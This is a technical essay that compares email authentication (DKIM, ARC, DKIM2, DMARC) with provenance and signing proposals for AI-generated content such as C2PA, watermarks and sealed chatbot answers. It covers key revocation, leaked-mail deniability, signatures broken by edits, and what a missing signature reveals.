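The second condition applies only if the certificate has been revoked. A photo signed in 2026 can then remain valid in 2036, long after the certificate has expired. Someone who steals the signing key in 2028 can't make a picture appear to date from 2026, because the authority would stamp it with the real time. If the owner knows when the theft happened, they can also revoke the certificate from that date without invalidating earlier pictures.

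People can reliably check a time-stamped signature only while the time-stamping authority's own key is safe and nobody has broken the algorithms involved, although C2PA's *Content Credentials* presents such signatures as checkable indefinitely. To keep a picture verifiable for decades, somebody would probably have to have it stamped again with a newer algorithm before the old one became unsafe.

Revocation also depends on software that checks for it. In 2025 Nikon announced that it would revoke all the C2PA certificates it had issued, after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign images fraudulently (Digital Camera World, *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*). PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) found that photographers could keep signing with certificates already on their cameras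 as long as they did not connect to Nikon's online service. Online checking tools still accepted the pictures, even though C2PA's software library included code to check for revocation. Revoking a DKIM key is simpler. The owner deletes the key or empties its record, and verifiers that look up the record afterwards can't use the key, though some may keep a copy of the old record for a while.

### Retired keys and stolen keys

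Flores changed the rules for old keys within days. Flores's draft of 3 August 2026 required verifiers to reject every seal made with a retired key, including seals made before the key was retired. A provider that wanted its old seals to remain valid could therefore never retire a key. The rule was reasonable for a stolen key but unsuitable for routine replacement, as Flores acknowledged in the draft.

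The current draft treats retired and compromised keys differently. If a provider marks a key as retired, seals dated before its retirement remain valid, but if the provider marks it as compromised, all its seals become invalid, whatever their date. The difference is necessary because the signer writes the date in the seal, so someone who steals the key can put in any date.

This rule also lets a provider disown embarrassing answers by reporting that its key was stolen, and a customer with a signed answer can't tell whether the report is true. Flores recommends keeping the result of the original check with a copy of that day's register. A public log of every version of the register would also help, but the draft leaves that for later work. An independent time stamp would show that the seal existed before the reported theft, but the seal would still fail under the current rule.

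| Design | Old signatures after routine replacement | Old signatures after theft of the key |
|---|---|---|
| DKIM | No longer verifiable once the owner removes the key, unless somebody kept a copy | The same, once the owner withdraws the key |
| *Sign your outputs* | Still verifiable with the key at its dated name | Not specified, beyond ordinary certificate revocation |
| C2PA with a time stamp | Still valid | Valid if stamped before the revocation took effect |
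| Paquin's proposal | Still valid, as the expired certificate stays on the website | Invalid once the owner removes the certificate |
| Flores, 3 August | Invalid | Invalid |
| Flores, current draft | Still valid | Invalid |

For content that people may check years later, C2PA has the best rule, because it doesn't rely on the signer's account of when it signed. But the rule requires a time stamp for each signature, which would be considerable extra work for a chatbot provider that serves millions of answers a day.

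### Leaked email

Long-lasting signatures create a problem that DKIM's designers did not plan for. An email's signature stays in its header after delivery, so anyone who breaks into a mailbox can steal the messages and prove that they are genuine. The signer cannot credibly deny having signed, a property called non-repudiation. Although the domain signs the email, the person who wrote it faces the consequences.

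In 2016 WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and displayed the result of the DKIM check on each message. News organisations, including ProPublica and the Associated Press, later used DKIM to authenticate other leaked emails, and the Associated Press released a tool to do so. *KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green) reports that Jon Callas, one of DKIM's original authors, has called this an unintended design flaw.

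Green asked Google to replace its DKIM keys regularly and publish the old private keys. Once a private key is public, anybody can write an email, date it to the period when the key was in use, and give it a valid signature. A valid signature from that period then no longer proves that a leaked message is genuine. Mail servers are unaffected because they have already checked the genuine messages and no longer accept the old key.

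Replacing keys and keeping the old ones secret doesn't stop people from verifying leaked mail. As diziet (2023) points out in *DKIM*, a newspaper could regularly download a provider's public keys and check the mail with its copies. An expiry date doesn't remove the evidence either. A message that diziet examined from the mail company Fastmail had a signature due to expire after one day, but it still passed more than two weeks later with the computer's clock set back. DKIM2's designers want old signatures to "have no value", according to a draft quoted by DMARCguard. Its 14-day limit achieves this for mail servers, but a journalist can ignore the limit.

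diziet wrote a program, dkim-rotate, that replaces keys and publishes the old ones automatically. Mail remains provable for a few days after sending, so a thief who acts quickly can still convince a newspaper. Green's critics raised a related objection. Someone with continuing access to a mailbox could have each message time-stamped as it arrived, and so prove later that the signature existed before the private key became public. Green accepts this but considers it a less urgent problem than thieves who break in once and take years of old mail.

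There is also a practical limit on how often a domain can change its keys. Specter and colleagues note that administrators often edit DNS by hand and make mistakes, and that other servers keep copies of old records. They propose two signature systems that would make old mail forgeable without frequent changes in DNS. KeyForge uses one long-lived public key but a series of short-lived signing keys, which the sender publishes after a delay. TimeForge replaces the signature with a proof of the following statement about a message m sent at time t:

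```
"I have the sender's signature on m"
   OR
"I have an official time stamp later than t + delay"
```

The proof shows that its maker had either the sender's signature or a suitable time stamp, without revealing which. When the message arrives, no suitable time stamp exists yet, so only someone with the sender's signature can make the proof. After the delay, anyone can get a suitable time stamp and therefore make a proof for any old message.

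The main argument against publishing old private keys is that leaks sometimes expose wrongdoing, and DKIM helps reporters tell genuine documents from fakes. Green replies that the same proof helps blackmailers, and that mail customers never asked for it. Specter and colleagues acknowledge that people would probably have found other ways to authenticate emails from someone as prominent as Podesta. Publishing old keys would therefore most help ordinary people, whose emails few reporters would spend weeks investigating.

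### Leaked chats and disputed advice

The designs for AI outputs treat lasting proof as a benefit. *Sign your outputs* argues that signatures should "live forever", so that a company can't deny giving bad medical or legal advice and a user can't invent advice that the model never gave. Flores describes a seal as "durable evidence" that its holder can show to anyone.

Suppose a thief copies a saved conversation in which somebody asked a chatbot about their drinking and how to hide it from their employer. At present the victim can say the thief made it up, since anyone can type a fake chat. If the app also saved the provider's seals and the exact requests, the thief can prove the provider gave those answers to those questions at those times. The seals don't name the user, whereas a DKIM signature covers the From address. But a long conversation often includes the user's job, town and relatives'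 names, which may be enough to identify them.

The risk depends partly on what the app stores. Email software keeps the signature automatically because it is part of the message. A seal arrives as separate data, so an app could check it and then delete it. The thief would then have only plain text that anyone could have typed.

Publishing expired private keys would protect this victim too, but it would also protect the provider. Suppose a patient has a signed answer that recommended a dangerous dose. Once the key was public, the provider could argue that anyone might have forged the answer. Google loses little if its email customers can disown their old messages, but an AI provider would gain from being able to disown its own answers, so its decision to publish keys is harder to trust.

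The time-stamp objection to Green's plan offers a partial solution. A patient who had the signed answer time-stamped on the day could still use it after the provider published the key, because only the provider could have signed it at that time. A thief who found the drinking conversation a year later could not get a time stamp for the earlier date. Users would then choose which answers to have lasting proof of, much as Green wants for email. But the patient would have to realise at the time that the answer might matter later, and people who trust bad advice usually don't.

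## What happens when others forward, edit or re-encode the content

Even innocent changes can break a signature, and in email the best-known cause is the mailing list, an address that passes each message it receives on to all its subscribers. Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) and Mailing Lists*, distinguishes four kinds:

| Kind of list | What it does | Effect on the author's signature |
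|---|---|---|
| Alias | Sends the message on unchanged to several addresses | The signature survives |
| Discussion list | Adapts the message for subscribers and sends it out again | The signature usually breaks |
| Newsletter | Sends out messages that its owner wrote | There is no earlier signature to break |
| Digest | Combines several messages into a new one | The new message needs a new signature |

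Discussion lists often add the list's name in square brackets before the subject and a footer with an unsubscribe link. Some redirect replies to the list, convert formatted messages to plain text, or replace large attachments with links. Each change breaks any signature that covers the altered part.

Ordinary mail servers make changes too. One server may send the "é" in "café" as two raw bytes, and another may rewrite them as `=C3=A9` for a system that accepts only basic characters. The recipient sees "café" either way, but the body hash changes. Servers also repair badly formed addresses, for example by putting quotation marks around the name in `J. Smith <js@example.com>`. DKIM's "relaxed" rules don't compensate for either change.

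### How many signatures survived

The most quoted figures come from OpenDKIM, a free DKIM software project that let organisations using its software choose to send it statistics about their mail. Kucherawy's *RFC4871 Implementation Report* (28 March 2011) reports the results for seven months and 11.4 million messages, about 28% of them signed, at 21 mail servers belonging to nine organisations. An earlier version (Kucherawy, 2010) covered only five weeks and six servers.

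| Signatures that passed | November 2010 | March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| All mail | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| Mailing-list traffic | 87.8% | 90.5% |
| Other mail | 94.9% | 93.5% |

A 90.5% pass rate for list traffic seems surprisingly high if discussion lists usually break signatures. The way OpenDKIM counted probably explains most of the discrepancy.

The project classified a message as list mail if it had any of several header fields, including those that offer a way to unsubscribe. Shop newsletters also have such a field, but the shop adds the footer before signing, so the footer doesn't break the signature. Newsletters were probably a large part of the sample, because 31.3% of all signatures covered the List-Unsubscribe field, which ordinary mail programs rarely add.

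The percentages also count whatever signatures were on a message when it arrived. If a mailing list removed the author's signature and added its own, OpenDKIM still recorded a pass.

In 28.3% of the errors, the verifier couldn't find the key in DNS, which can happen whether or not a message was changed on the way. These failures lower the pass rate for both list mail and other mail, and make the effect of lists look smaller.

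A few signers used the body-length limit, which lets others add text at the end of a message. About 3% of all signatures had a limit that covered at least part of the body. Somebody had added text after signing in 92.5% of those cases, so most would have failed without the limit.

The gap between mailing-list traffic and other mail shrank from 7.1 to 3 percentage points as more servers joined, so its size depended on which servers took part. Hansen (2010), in *Some very early implementation report details from OpenDKIM*, was surprised to see no failures from changed message bodies in the first data, having expected mailing lists to cause some.

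Kucherawy also includes a one-day summary from AOL, then a large mail provider, which has more detail on changes to the text. Of 1.4 billion signatures, 85.7% passed and 5.6% failed because the body had changed, the most common reason for failure that AOL listed. All these figures are more than fifteen years old, and none measures how often an author's signature still verifies after a message passes through a discussion list.

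### The list signs again

The simplest remedy is for the mailing list to sign the message it has altered. Kucherawy recommends that the list first check the author's signature and record the result in a header field. If its changes will break that signature, the list should then remove the signature and sign the whole new message, including the recorded result. Removing the old signature protects subscribers whose mail services wrongly penalise messages with broken signatures.

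Suppose Alice, at example.net, writes to a mailing list at lists.example.org, and Bob is a subscriber. Bob's server can confirm that the list sent this version of the message, but it has to rely on the result the list recorded for whether example.net signed the original. The list's signature also names a different domain from Alice's From address, so it can't satisfy DMARC.

Mailing lists could avoid the problem by leaving messages alone and putting their unsubscribe links in header fields. Kucherawy recommends this too, but concedes that footers are "not expected to fade regardless of what documents any standards body might produce".

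### ARC

The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which the IETF published as an experiment in 2019, turned the recorded result into a formal system. Andersen, Long and colleagues (2018), in *Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol*, describe it as a "chain of custody" that shows who handled a message and what each handler's checks found. When Alice's message reaches the list, the list checks her domain's signature, makes its changes and adds three header fields. In simplified form:

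```
ARC-Authentication-Results: i=1; lists.example.org;
                            dkim=pass header.d=example.net
ARC-Message-Signature:      i=1; d=lists.example.org;
                            (signature on the altered message)
ARC-Seal:                   i=1; d=lists.example.org;
                            (signature on the ARC fields)
```

A second handler would add three more fields with `i=2`, and its seal would also cover the first three. Bob's server checks the seals and the most recent message signature. If they are valid, they show that the list reported a pass for example.net, and the server may accept the message even though Alice's signature no longer verifies.

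ARC is weak because the list could have made up the result. A spammer who controls spam.example can write a message from a bank, add a false result showing that the bank's signature passed, and seal it. Every ARC signature is then valid. Bob's server needs to know in advance which handlers report honestly, and a small mail service has no good way to find out. According to Red Sift's *IETF calls for end of ARC experiment* (2025), ARC failed to scale because the internet has no general reputation system for handlers.

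Even with a reliable reputation system, ARC would have been only moderately useful. If Bob's server trusted the list completely, it could accept anything the list signed, without ARC. ARC helps mainly when a receiver trusts a list to report its checks accurately but not to filter out spam.

Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, call for an end to the experiment and recommend that unrelated senders and receivers stop relying on ARC. Their document was still a draft in November 2026. *Calls for adioption of documents*, a message to the IETF's DKIM mailing list, similarly argues that ARC's approach of trusting someone else's check has not caught on and probably never will, so receivers need to be able to undo changes to a message and check the original signature themselves.

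### DKIM2 and a list that adds a footer

*DKIM Transformations* (Kucherawy, 2020) had already proposed a public register of reversible changes. A mailing list would state which of these changes it had made, and the receiver would reverse them. The proposal depended on lists making only registered changes.

Even if most lists only add footers, a register of their changes could be complicated. Many emails contain the same text twice, once plain and once formatted as a web page, and a list may add a different footer to each. The mailing-list contributor would have preferred a design based on what lists usually do, but came to accept that describing those changes precisely would be very complex.

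In DKIM2, a handler instead writes a "recipe", a short set of instructions for rebuilding the previous version from the current one. Suppose Alice sends this message to the gardening list:

```
Subject: Meeting

Hi all,
The meeting is on Tuesday.
Alice
```

Her server records the hashes of the header and body in a Message-Instance field numbered 1 and signs it for example.net. The list then adds a subject tag, a List-Id field and a two-line footer:

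```
Subject: [garden] Meeting
List-Id: <garden.lists.example.org>

Hi all,
The meeting is on Tuesday.
Alice
--
Unsubscribe: https://lists.example.org/garden
```

The list adds a second Message-Instance field with the new hashes and this recipe, which it encodes in base64:

```
{"h": {"subject": [{"d": ["Meeting"]}],
       "list-id": []},
 "b": [{"c": [1, 3]}]}
```

Here `h` is for the header and `b` for the body. A `d` step supplies text, so the first line restores the old subject. The empty brackets after `list-id` mean the original had no such field. The `c` step copies lines 1 to 3 of the current body, which leaves out the footer. The list then signs for lists.example.org, and its signature covers both Message-Instance fields and example.net's earlier signature.

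Bob's server works backwards:

1. It checks the list's signature and compares the message that arrived with the second set of hashes.
2. It follows the recipe to rebuild Alice's message, and compares the result with the first set of hashes.
3. It checks example.net's signature on that first set.

If everything matches, the server has verified that example.net signed the original and that lists.example.org made these changes. If the footer contains a link to a fraudulent website, the server can attribute it to the list without damaging example.net's reputation. If the list had also changed "Tuesday" to "Thursday" without recording it, the recipe would produce a message with the wrong day, and step 2 would fail.

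But the list could change "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in Alice's message and record the change. The recipe would restore "Tuesday" for verification, so every check would pass, but Bob would still read "Thursday" in a message from Alice. Clayton and colleagues state that a pass doesn't show whether a recorded change is harmless. The draft leaves that judgement to the receiver, which has to look at what changed if it wants to protect Bob.

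Recipes are also impractical for some changes. A recipe for reversing the removal of a five-megabyte attachment would have to contain the attachment, which defeats the purpose of removing it. A handler can instead declare that nobody can rebuild the old body. The message then no longer counts as fully verified, and the next receiver has to decide whether to accept it. Clayton and colleagues expect this mainly where the handler and the receiver have a contract, such as when a company pays an outside service to remove dangerous attachments.

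Re-encoding a message can change every line, so a recipe for undoing it may be about as long as the message. DKIM2 mostly tries to prevent these changes by requiring the sender to sign the message in the form it will travel in. If the sender converts "é" to `=C3=A9` before signing, later servers have less reason to alter it.

*DKIM2* (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2025) bases its case for the new system on lessons from ARC. DKIM2 keeps ARC's numbered chain, in which each handler's signature covers the earlier ones, and adds the delivery addresses that make replay harder. The main difference is that Bob's server can repeat the check on Alice's message under DKIM2, whereas under ARC it had to trust the list's report that the message once passed.

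All this requires mailing list operators to install new software. If a list running old software adds a footer without a recipe, the DKIM2 signature breaks much as a DKIM signature does now. But a server that forwards a message without changing its content or delivery addresses doesn't need to support DKIM2.

### Chains of edits in C2PA

Cropping or compressing a picture breaks the hard binding in its manifest. C2PA's answer is for each editing program to add a manifest of its own. Suppose a magazine's designer generates a picture with an AI provider's tool and crops it in a program that supports C2PA. The program checks the existing manifest, keeps it in the file and signs a new one. In outline, the file then contains:

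```
Manifest 2   signer:   the maker of the editing program
             actions:  opened, cropped
             hash of:  the cropped picture
             parent:   Manifest 1, with the result of the check

Manifest 1   signer:   the AI provider
             actions:  created
             hash of:  the original picture
```

In C2PA, the earlier picture is an "ingredient" of the new one. If the designer combines three pictures, the new manifest can list all three, and each may have its own history. A reader who opens the cropped picture in C2PA software can see that an AI provider signed the original and that somebody later cropped it.

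This resembles DKIM2, but like ARC it relies on an intermediary's report of an earlier check. The reader's software can check both signatures and compare the cropped picture with the hash in Manifest 2. It can't check the original picture against the hash in Manifest 1, because the file no longer contains that picture, so it relies on the editing program's report that the original matched when the designer opened it. A dishonestly written program could attach a genuine manifest to an unrelated picture and record the difference as a crop.

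C2PA has a common list of whom to trust, which ARC lacked. The conformance programme and trust list give readers some reason to believe the editing program's report, but readers can't use them to judge whether an edit was fair. Cropping a picture can remove empty sky or the one person whose presence contradicts the caption, and the manifest may record "cropped" in both cases. C2PA lets the editing program include a small preview of the original, which would help a careful reader notice what was removed.

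DKIM2's recipes for undoing changes would not work well for pictures. Reducing a picture from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,000 by 750 leaves one sixteenth of the pixels, so a recipe would have to contain most of the original. It would be simpler to keep the original file and let people compare the two.

### OpenAI's combination of metadata and watermarks

The chain of manifests ends when a program drops the metadata. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (19 May 2026) acknowledges that C2PA metadata can be lost when files are uploaded or downloaded, and that resizing, screenshots and changes of file format can break it. OpenAI had been adding Content Credentials to its images since 2024, but the post doesn't report how often the credentials survive or which platforms keep them, so there are no figures to compare with OpenDKIM's pass rates.

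OpenAI announced three measures:

- It had joined C2PA's conformance programme, so that platforms could recognise its manifests and pass them on.
- It began adding SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API.
- It opened a preview of a public web page where anyone can upload an image and check it for both signals.

The watermark is mainly for pictures that have lost their manifests. On 31 July OpenAI extended the watermark and the checking tool to audio. On 5 October it announced it was extending this work to text in the EU, to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's checking page now also accepts PDFs.

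Developers can run the same checks from their own software and get a separate result for each signal, with no overall verdict. In an example from OpenAI, the C2PA result for an image includes the company that signed it, the model and the time of generation to the second.

Suppose somebody generates a picture of a flooded street, takes a screenshot and posts it. The manifest is gone, but the tool may still find the watermark. If it does, a journalist learns that the picture came from OpenAI's tools, but not which model made it or when. The journalist also can't tell whether somebody has since painted a false street sign into it, because a watermark designed to survive changes doesn't reveal them. A similar unrecorded change to an email would break its DKIM2 signature.

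According to OpenAI, even a positive result indicates only that its tools generated or exported the content, so the picture could be a real photograph that somebody edited in ChatGPT. The tool also can't identify pictures from other companies' models. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* notes that the measures apply only to OpenAI's own products. OpenAI said in May that it aimed to support checks across platforms in the following months.

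### Who has a reason to preserve a signature

The comparison with email works best for large platforms. A social network resembles a mailing list because one operator handles many items and alters them in predictable ways. When the network shrinks a picture, its software could keep the old manifest and add a new one that records the resizing. C2PA already provides a format for this, so a few large companies could preserve the history of many pictures.

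Platforms have less incentive than mailing list operators to keep content verifiable. A list exists to deliver mail, and subscribers soon complain to its operator if other servers reject its messages. DKIM2 would also send reports of failed deliveries back through each handler. A picture displays the same with or without a manifest, so a platform that drops the manifest may never receive a complaint. It may also have good reasons to remove metadata, such as hiding where a user took a photo.

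Unlike a mail handler, someone who copies a chatbot's answer into a forum post usually loses nothing by leaving the signature behind. In theory, a recipe could undo the small changes that copying makes, and restoring a single space that a word processor replaced would take only a few bytes. But the word processor and the forum have no shared format for passing on a signature or a recipe. When a mailing list breaks a DKIM signature, the receiver can often still see which domain signed the message, whereas the forum's readers see only the text.

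## Deciding what a missing or failed signature means

Much of the content that reaches a reader will have no valid signature, either because nobody signed it or because somebody has since copied or altered it. For DKIM, Crocker and colleagues advise receiving servers to treat a message whose signatures have all failed as if it were unsigned, and not to reject a message only because its signatures are missing or have failed. Engineers call this failing open. A system that fails closed rejects whatever does not pass the check.

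### Why DKIM fails open

A signature can fail through no fault of the signer, and the receiver often can't find out why. If the key is missing from DNS, the owner may have removed it, or somebody may have altered the selector in transit. If the message has no signature, the sender may not have signed it, or a filter may have deleted the signature. Crocker and colleagues warn that rejecting all such mail would cause "severe interoperability problems".

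Treating failed signatures more harshly than missing ones would also mainly penalize honest senders whose messages a server had reformatted. An attacker who alters a signed message knows that the signature will fail and can delete it. The honest senders would do better not to sign at all.

The rule still lets receivers be suspicious of unverified mail. Crocker and colleagues consider it reasonable to give such mail no trust and no credit for the domain's good reputation, so it has to pass the spam filter without that help. They allow an exception when two organisations have agreed to exchange only signed mail. Either may then reject a message from the other that lacks a valid signature.

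Failing open allowed DKIM to be adopted gradually. When the standard was new, a receiver that required signatures would have rejected nearly all its mail. Failing open let domains start signing and receivers start checking without waiting for each other.

Even after years of DKIM adoption, rejecting every message with a missing or failed signature would have blocked a lot of mail. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), in *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, studied more than a year of Gmail's connections with other mail servers. In April 2015, 83% of the messages Gmail received had a DKIM signature, so rejecting the rest would have blocked about one message in six. Of the signed messages, about 6% failed the check, mostly because of weak keys, withdrawn keys or technical errors. In about a fifth of the failures, the signature didn't match the content, and the researchers couldn't tell tampering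 from misconfiguration.

### The price of failing open

A forger can imitate a bank without breaking DKIM's cryptography by putting the bank's address in the From field and leaving out the signature. The receiver sees an unsigned message, like many others, and DKIM gives it no way to learn that the bank signs all its mail. Durumeric and colleagues point out that without a published policy, the receiver can't tell whether the sender left the signature out on purpose or a forger sent the message.

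A downgrade attack removes a protection so that the other side falls back to having none. Durumeric and colleagues say email's policies generally favour failing open, and they found large-scale downgrades in the encryption of mail between servers. A sending server requests encryption with the STARTTLS command. If the receiving server doesn't appear to recognise the command, the sender normally transmits the message unencrypted.

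The researchers found 41,405 servers where something had corrupted this command or the server's offer to accept it, often by replacing the letters with "XXXXXXXX". In one week of April 2015, 96% of the mail that Gmail received from Tunisia came from affected servers. In many cases the likely cause was security equipment that removes encryption to inspect mail, so the people who installed it may have meant no harm. But the messages crossed the internet in readable form, and users got no warning.

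Deleting a DKIM signature is easy because it requires no key or calculation. A longer key or a better algorithm doesn't prevent it, so the receiver needs some other way to know that the message should have been signed.

### ADSP, a policy that few domains used

The IETF's first standard for this purpose was Author Domain Signing Practices (ADSP), published in 2009. A domain could announce its signing habits in a TXT record:

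```
_adsp._domainkey.example.com.  IN  TXT  "dkim=discardable"
```

The value "all" meant that the domain signed all its mail. With "discardable", the domain also asked receivers to throw away any message without a valid signature. With "unknown", it made no promise. Only a signature by the domain in the From address counted, so a forger couldn't satisfy the policy by signing as another domain.

A strict ADSP setting could suit a bank's automated statements, but it was risky for a domain whose users wrote to mailing lists, which often break signatures. The standard discouraged strict settings for such domains. The IETF's *Change the status of ADSP (RFC 5617) to Historic* (2013) reported almost no use of ADSP, no evidence of the expected benefits and some evidence of harm. In *Last Call* (2013), Levine, who co-wrote ADSP, supported retiring it and called it "basically an experiment that failed".

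One harm was that mailing lists removed subscribers whose addresses still worked. Suppose Alice writes to a list from a domain with a strict policy. Her signature no longer verifies on the list's copy, so Bob's server enforces her domain's policy and rejects the message. If this happens repeatedly, the list's software treats Bob's address as broken and unsubscribes him.

### How DMARC connects a signature to the visible sender

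DMARC, which replaced ADSP in practice, also relies on a policy in DNS. The record for a bank might be:

```
_dmarc.bank.example.  IN  TXT
    "v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@bank.example"
```

The `p` tag has three possible values. With "none", the owner asks for no special treatment of mail that fails. With "quarantine", the owner asks receivers to treat it as suspicious, for example by putting it in the spam folder. With "reject", the owner asks them to refuse it.

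DMARC accepts either a DKIM signature or a successful SPF check of the sending machine, but in both cases the domain has to match the one in the From address:

```
pass  =  (valid DKIM signature  AND  signing domain matches From)
     OR  (SPF pass  AND  return-address domain matches From)
```

By default, two domains match if they belong to the same organisation's part of DNS, so `mail.bank.example` matches `bank.example`. The owner can instead require identical names. The following messages all have `alerts@bank.example` in the From field:

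| Message | DKIM result | DMARC result |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by mail.bank.example | Valid | Pass |
| Signed by a forger as example.org | Valid | Fail, because the domains don't match |
| Unsigned, from a forger's machine | No signature | Fail |
| Unsigned, from a machine on the bank's SPF list, with a return address at bank.example | No signature | Pass |

The second row shows the main improvement over DKIM, which is that a valid signature under an unrelated domain no longer helps someone imitate the bank. But the forger can still register a similar-looking domain, or write the bank's name in front of an unrelated address. The IETF acknowledges that DMARC protects only the exact domain.

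DMARC treats a failed signature the same as a missing one. The IETF leaves any distinction between them outside the standard, so attaching a broken signature wouldn't help the forger in the third row, and an honest sender whose signature fails is no worse off than if it hadn't signed. The DMARC policy changes what may happen to both kinds of message.

The `rua` tag gives an address for reports, which receivers should send at least once a day. The reports show the owner which machines are sending mail under the domain and how much of it fails. A company can start with a policy of "none", discover that its invoicing service doesn't sign properly, and fix the problem before it asks receivers to reject mail. The IETF warns that this may take many months.

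When a bank emails a graduate at a university address that forwards all mail to a private mailbox, the SPF check usually fails because the university's server isn't on the bank's SPF list. The bank's DKIM signature normally survives forwarding. The IETF therefore requires any domain that publishes "reject" to sign its mail and not rely on SPF alone.

### Yahoo and AOL in April 2014

Mailing lists remained a problem. When a list's footer breaks Alice's signature, the message can't pass on SPF instead, because the list sends from its own machine, usually with its own return address. Alice's genuine message then fails DMARC just as a forgery would.

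In early April 2014 Yahoo published a DMARC policy of "reject" for yahoo.com, a domain with a very large number of ordinary users. CircleID's *yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list* (2014) describes a message that a woman sent to her church mailing list from her Yahoo address. Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself rejected copies of it, which produced error reports for subscribers at all four services.

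*DMARC from the perspective of the listadmin* (2014), a complaint from someone who ran several small community lists, reports that about a third of the addresses on almost all the lists began to reject mail from Yahoo users. The administrator thought Gmail was ignoring Yahoo's policy, which doesn't fit the church list's experience. AOL adopted the same policy a few days after Yahoo.

Grooten (2014), in *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists*, suggests that Yahoo accepted this damage probably because forgers were abusing its domain heavily and too few of its users subscribed to mailing lists for Yahoo to care about them. If so, the decision may have made sense for Yahoo, but much of the damage fell on other people. List administrators had to repair their software, and subscribers elsewhere missed messages.

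The lists eventually adapted by changing the From field. If Alice writes from `alice@example.net`, the list may replace her address with its own, or with something like:

```
alice=example.net@user.lists.example.org
```

The message then passes, because the visible sender address is now in the list's domain, which the list can sign for. But Bob no longer sees Alice's real address in the From field. A policy meant to make that field more reliable has led lists to remove accurate information from it. According to the IETF, all mailing list software now has a workaround like this, and list operators accept it as "a fact of life".

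### DMARC in 2026

In the current standard, from May 2026, the IETF advises domains not to publish "reject" if their users may write to mailing lists. A domain owner who still wants to publish "reject" should first publish "none" for at least a month, then "quarantine" for an equally long period, and compare the results.

Receivers must not reject a message solely because the domain's policy is "reject". They must also consider other evidence, such as the message's content or what they know about the domain's normal mail. If they have none, they must treat the policy as "quarantine", although another passage of the same standard makes this only a recommendation. A published policy has therefore become one piece of evidence among several, even for a domain whose owner promises to authenticate all its mail.

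Practice is stricter than this. The IETF admits that few receivers make allowances for mailing lists, that many still reject list mail with an unchanged From field, and that its advice is unlikely to change this. Enough receivers check policies for the problem to matter. For *Measuring Email Sender Validation in the Wild* (2021), Deccio, Yadav and colleagues sent a security notice to addresses at 26,695 domains in October 2020. As many as 85% of the domains' mail servers checked SPF, and over half checked all three of SPF, DKIM and DMARC. These figures are six years old, and a server that looks up a policy doesn't necessarily follow it.

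### "Did this come from provider X?"

For AI outputs, the closest equivalent of a DMARC policy is `p=all` in the draft by Flores, with which a provider promises to seal every response. This promise is most useful to software that knows which provider it asked.

Suppose a hospital's software sends questions to provider X through a routing service, and the service returns an unsigned answer from another model. If X has promised to sign all its answers, the software has grounds to refuse this one. Without that promise, the missing signature would look normal.

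Flores calls the policy the "sole defense" against this kind of removal, so an attacker has a strong reason to hide it. Under DMARC, if the DNS lookup fails, the receiver can't apply the policy. In Flores's stricter draft of 3 August, the provider declares its policy in the register as well as in DNS, and the software uses the register's copy if the lookup fails. If the two disagree, `all` takes priority. The stricter rule makes sense because someone who can remove a seal can often interfere with DNS too.

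Flores also recommends that the software store a provider's promise and flag it as suspicious if the promise later disappears. Web browsers have a similar protection. A website can instruct a browser to use only encrypted connections in future, so an attacker can't force an unencrypted connection on the next visit. Durumeric and colleagues noted in 2015 that email had no comparable mechanism.

A provider that publishes `p=all` too early could repeat Yahoo's mistake. The same model may reach customers through the provider's own app, its API and several cloud companies, and if one of them dropped the seals, customers' software would refuse genuine answers. DMARC's reports help a domain owner find such gaps, but the 3 August draft has no equivalent. A provider could seal its answers for months under the other setting, `none`, but it wouldn't learn from customers' software which answers had arrived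 without a seal.

If a provider has no such policy, the software reports that an answer is unsigned but doesn't treat this as an error. Developers can then install the software before any provider starts signing, much as receivers could check DKIM before most senders used it.

The promise is much less useful once an answer leaves the software that requested it. If someone posts a paragraph on a forum and attributes it to X's chatbot, `p=all` means only that X would have sealed the answer when it served it. Copying the text normally drops the seal, so readers can't use a missing seal to tell a genuine quotation from an invented one.

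A provider that signs every output could use that policy to disown a genuine answer. For example, a patient might copy a chatbot's advice to take a dangerous dose without saving the signature. The provider could truthfully reply that it signs everything and that this text has no signature. That wouldn't prove the text is fake. Anyone judging it would first need to know whether the patient's app kept signatures at all.

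A broken seal is no better evidence of origin than a missing one. Anyone can copy a genuine seal from one of X's answers and attach it to an insult that X's model never wrote. The check would fail, but it would also fail for a real answer in which a word processor had replaced one space. If readers took a broken seal to mean "X's answer, slightly altered", a prankster could attribute almost anything to X. Readers should therefore follow DKIM's rule and ignore a broken seal when deciding who wrote the text, although an investigator might still want to know why the check failed.

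### "Was this made by any AI?"

A teacher with an essay or a moderator with a suspicious post usually wants to know whether any AI wrote it, with no particular provider in mind. An email always has a From address, so the receiver knows whose policy to look up. An unsigned essay doesn't identify a provider, and no domain owner can publish a policy for all AI models. Most people don't sign what they write either, so a missing signature is normal for human work.

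An invented example shows how little a missing or failed signature reveals. Of 1,000 posts on a forum, AI models wrote 300 and people wrote 700. The providers signed 150 of the AI posts. Most of those signatures disappeared or broke when users copied the text, and only 15 posts still have a valid one.

| | AI-made | Human-made | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| No valid signature | 285 | 700 | 985 |
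| All posts | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The 15 valid signatures identify 15 AI posts with near certainty. For each of the other 985 posts, the chance that an AI wrote it is 285 out of 985, or about 29%, barely below the 30% the moderator would have estimated before checking any signatures.

More generally, let p be the share of all posts that AI models wrote, and k the share of those AI posts that still have a valid signature. If human posts have no AI signatures, then

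```
P(AI | no valid signature)  =  p × (1 − k) / (1 − p × k)
```

In the example, p is 0.3 and k is 15/300, or 0.05. If all 150 signatures had survived, k would be 0.5, and about 18% of the posts without a valid signature would still be AI-made. To bring that figure down to 10%, about 74% of all AI posts would have to keep a valid signature. Better handling by forums would not be enough, because providers signed only half the AI posts. Many more providers would have to sign, including people who run open models on their own computers.

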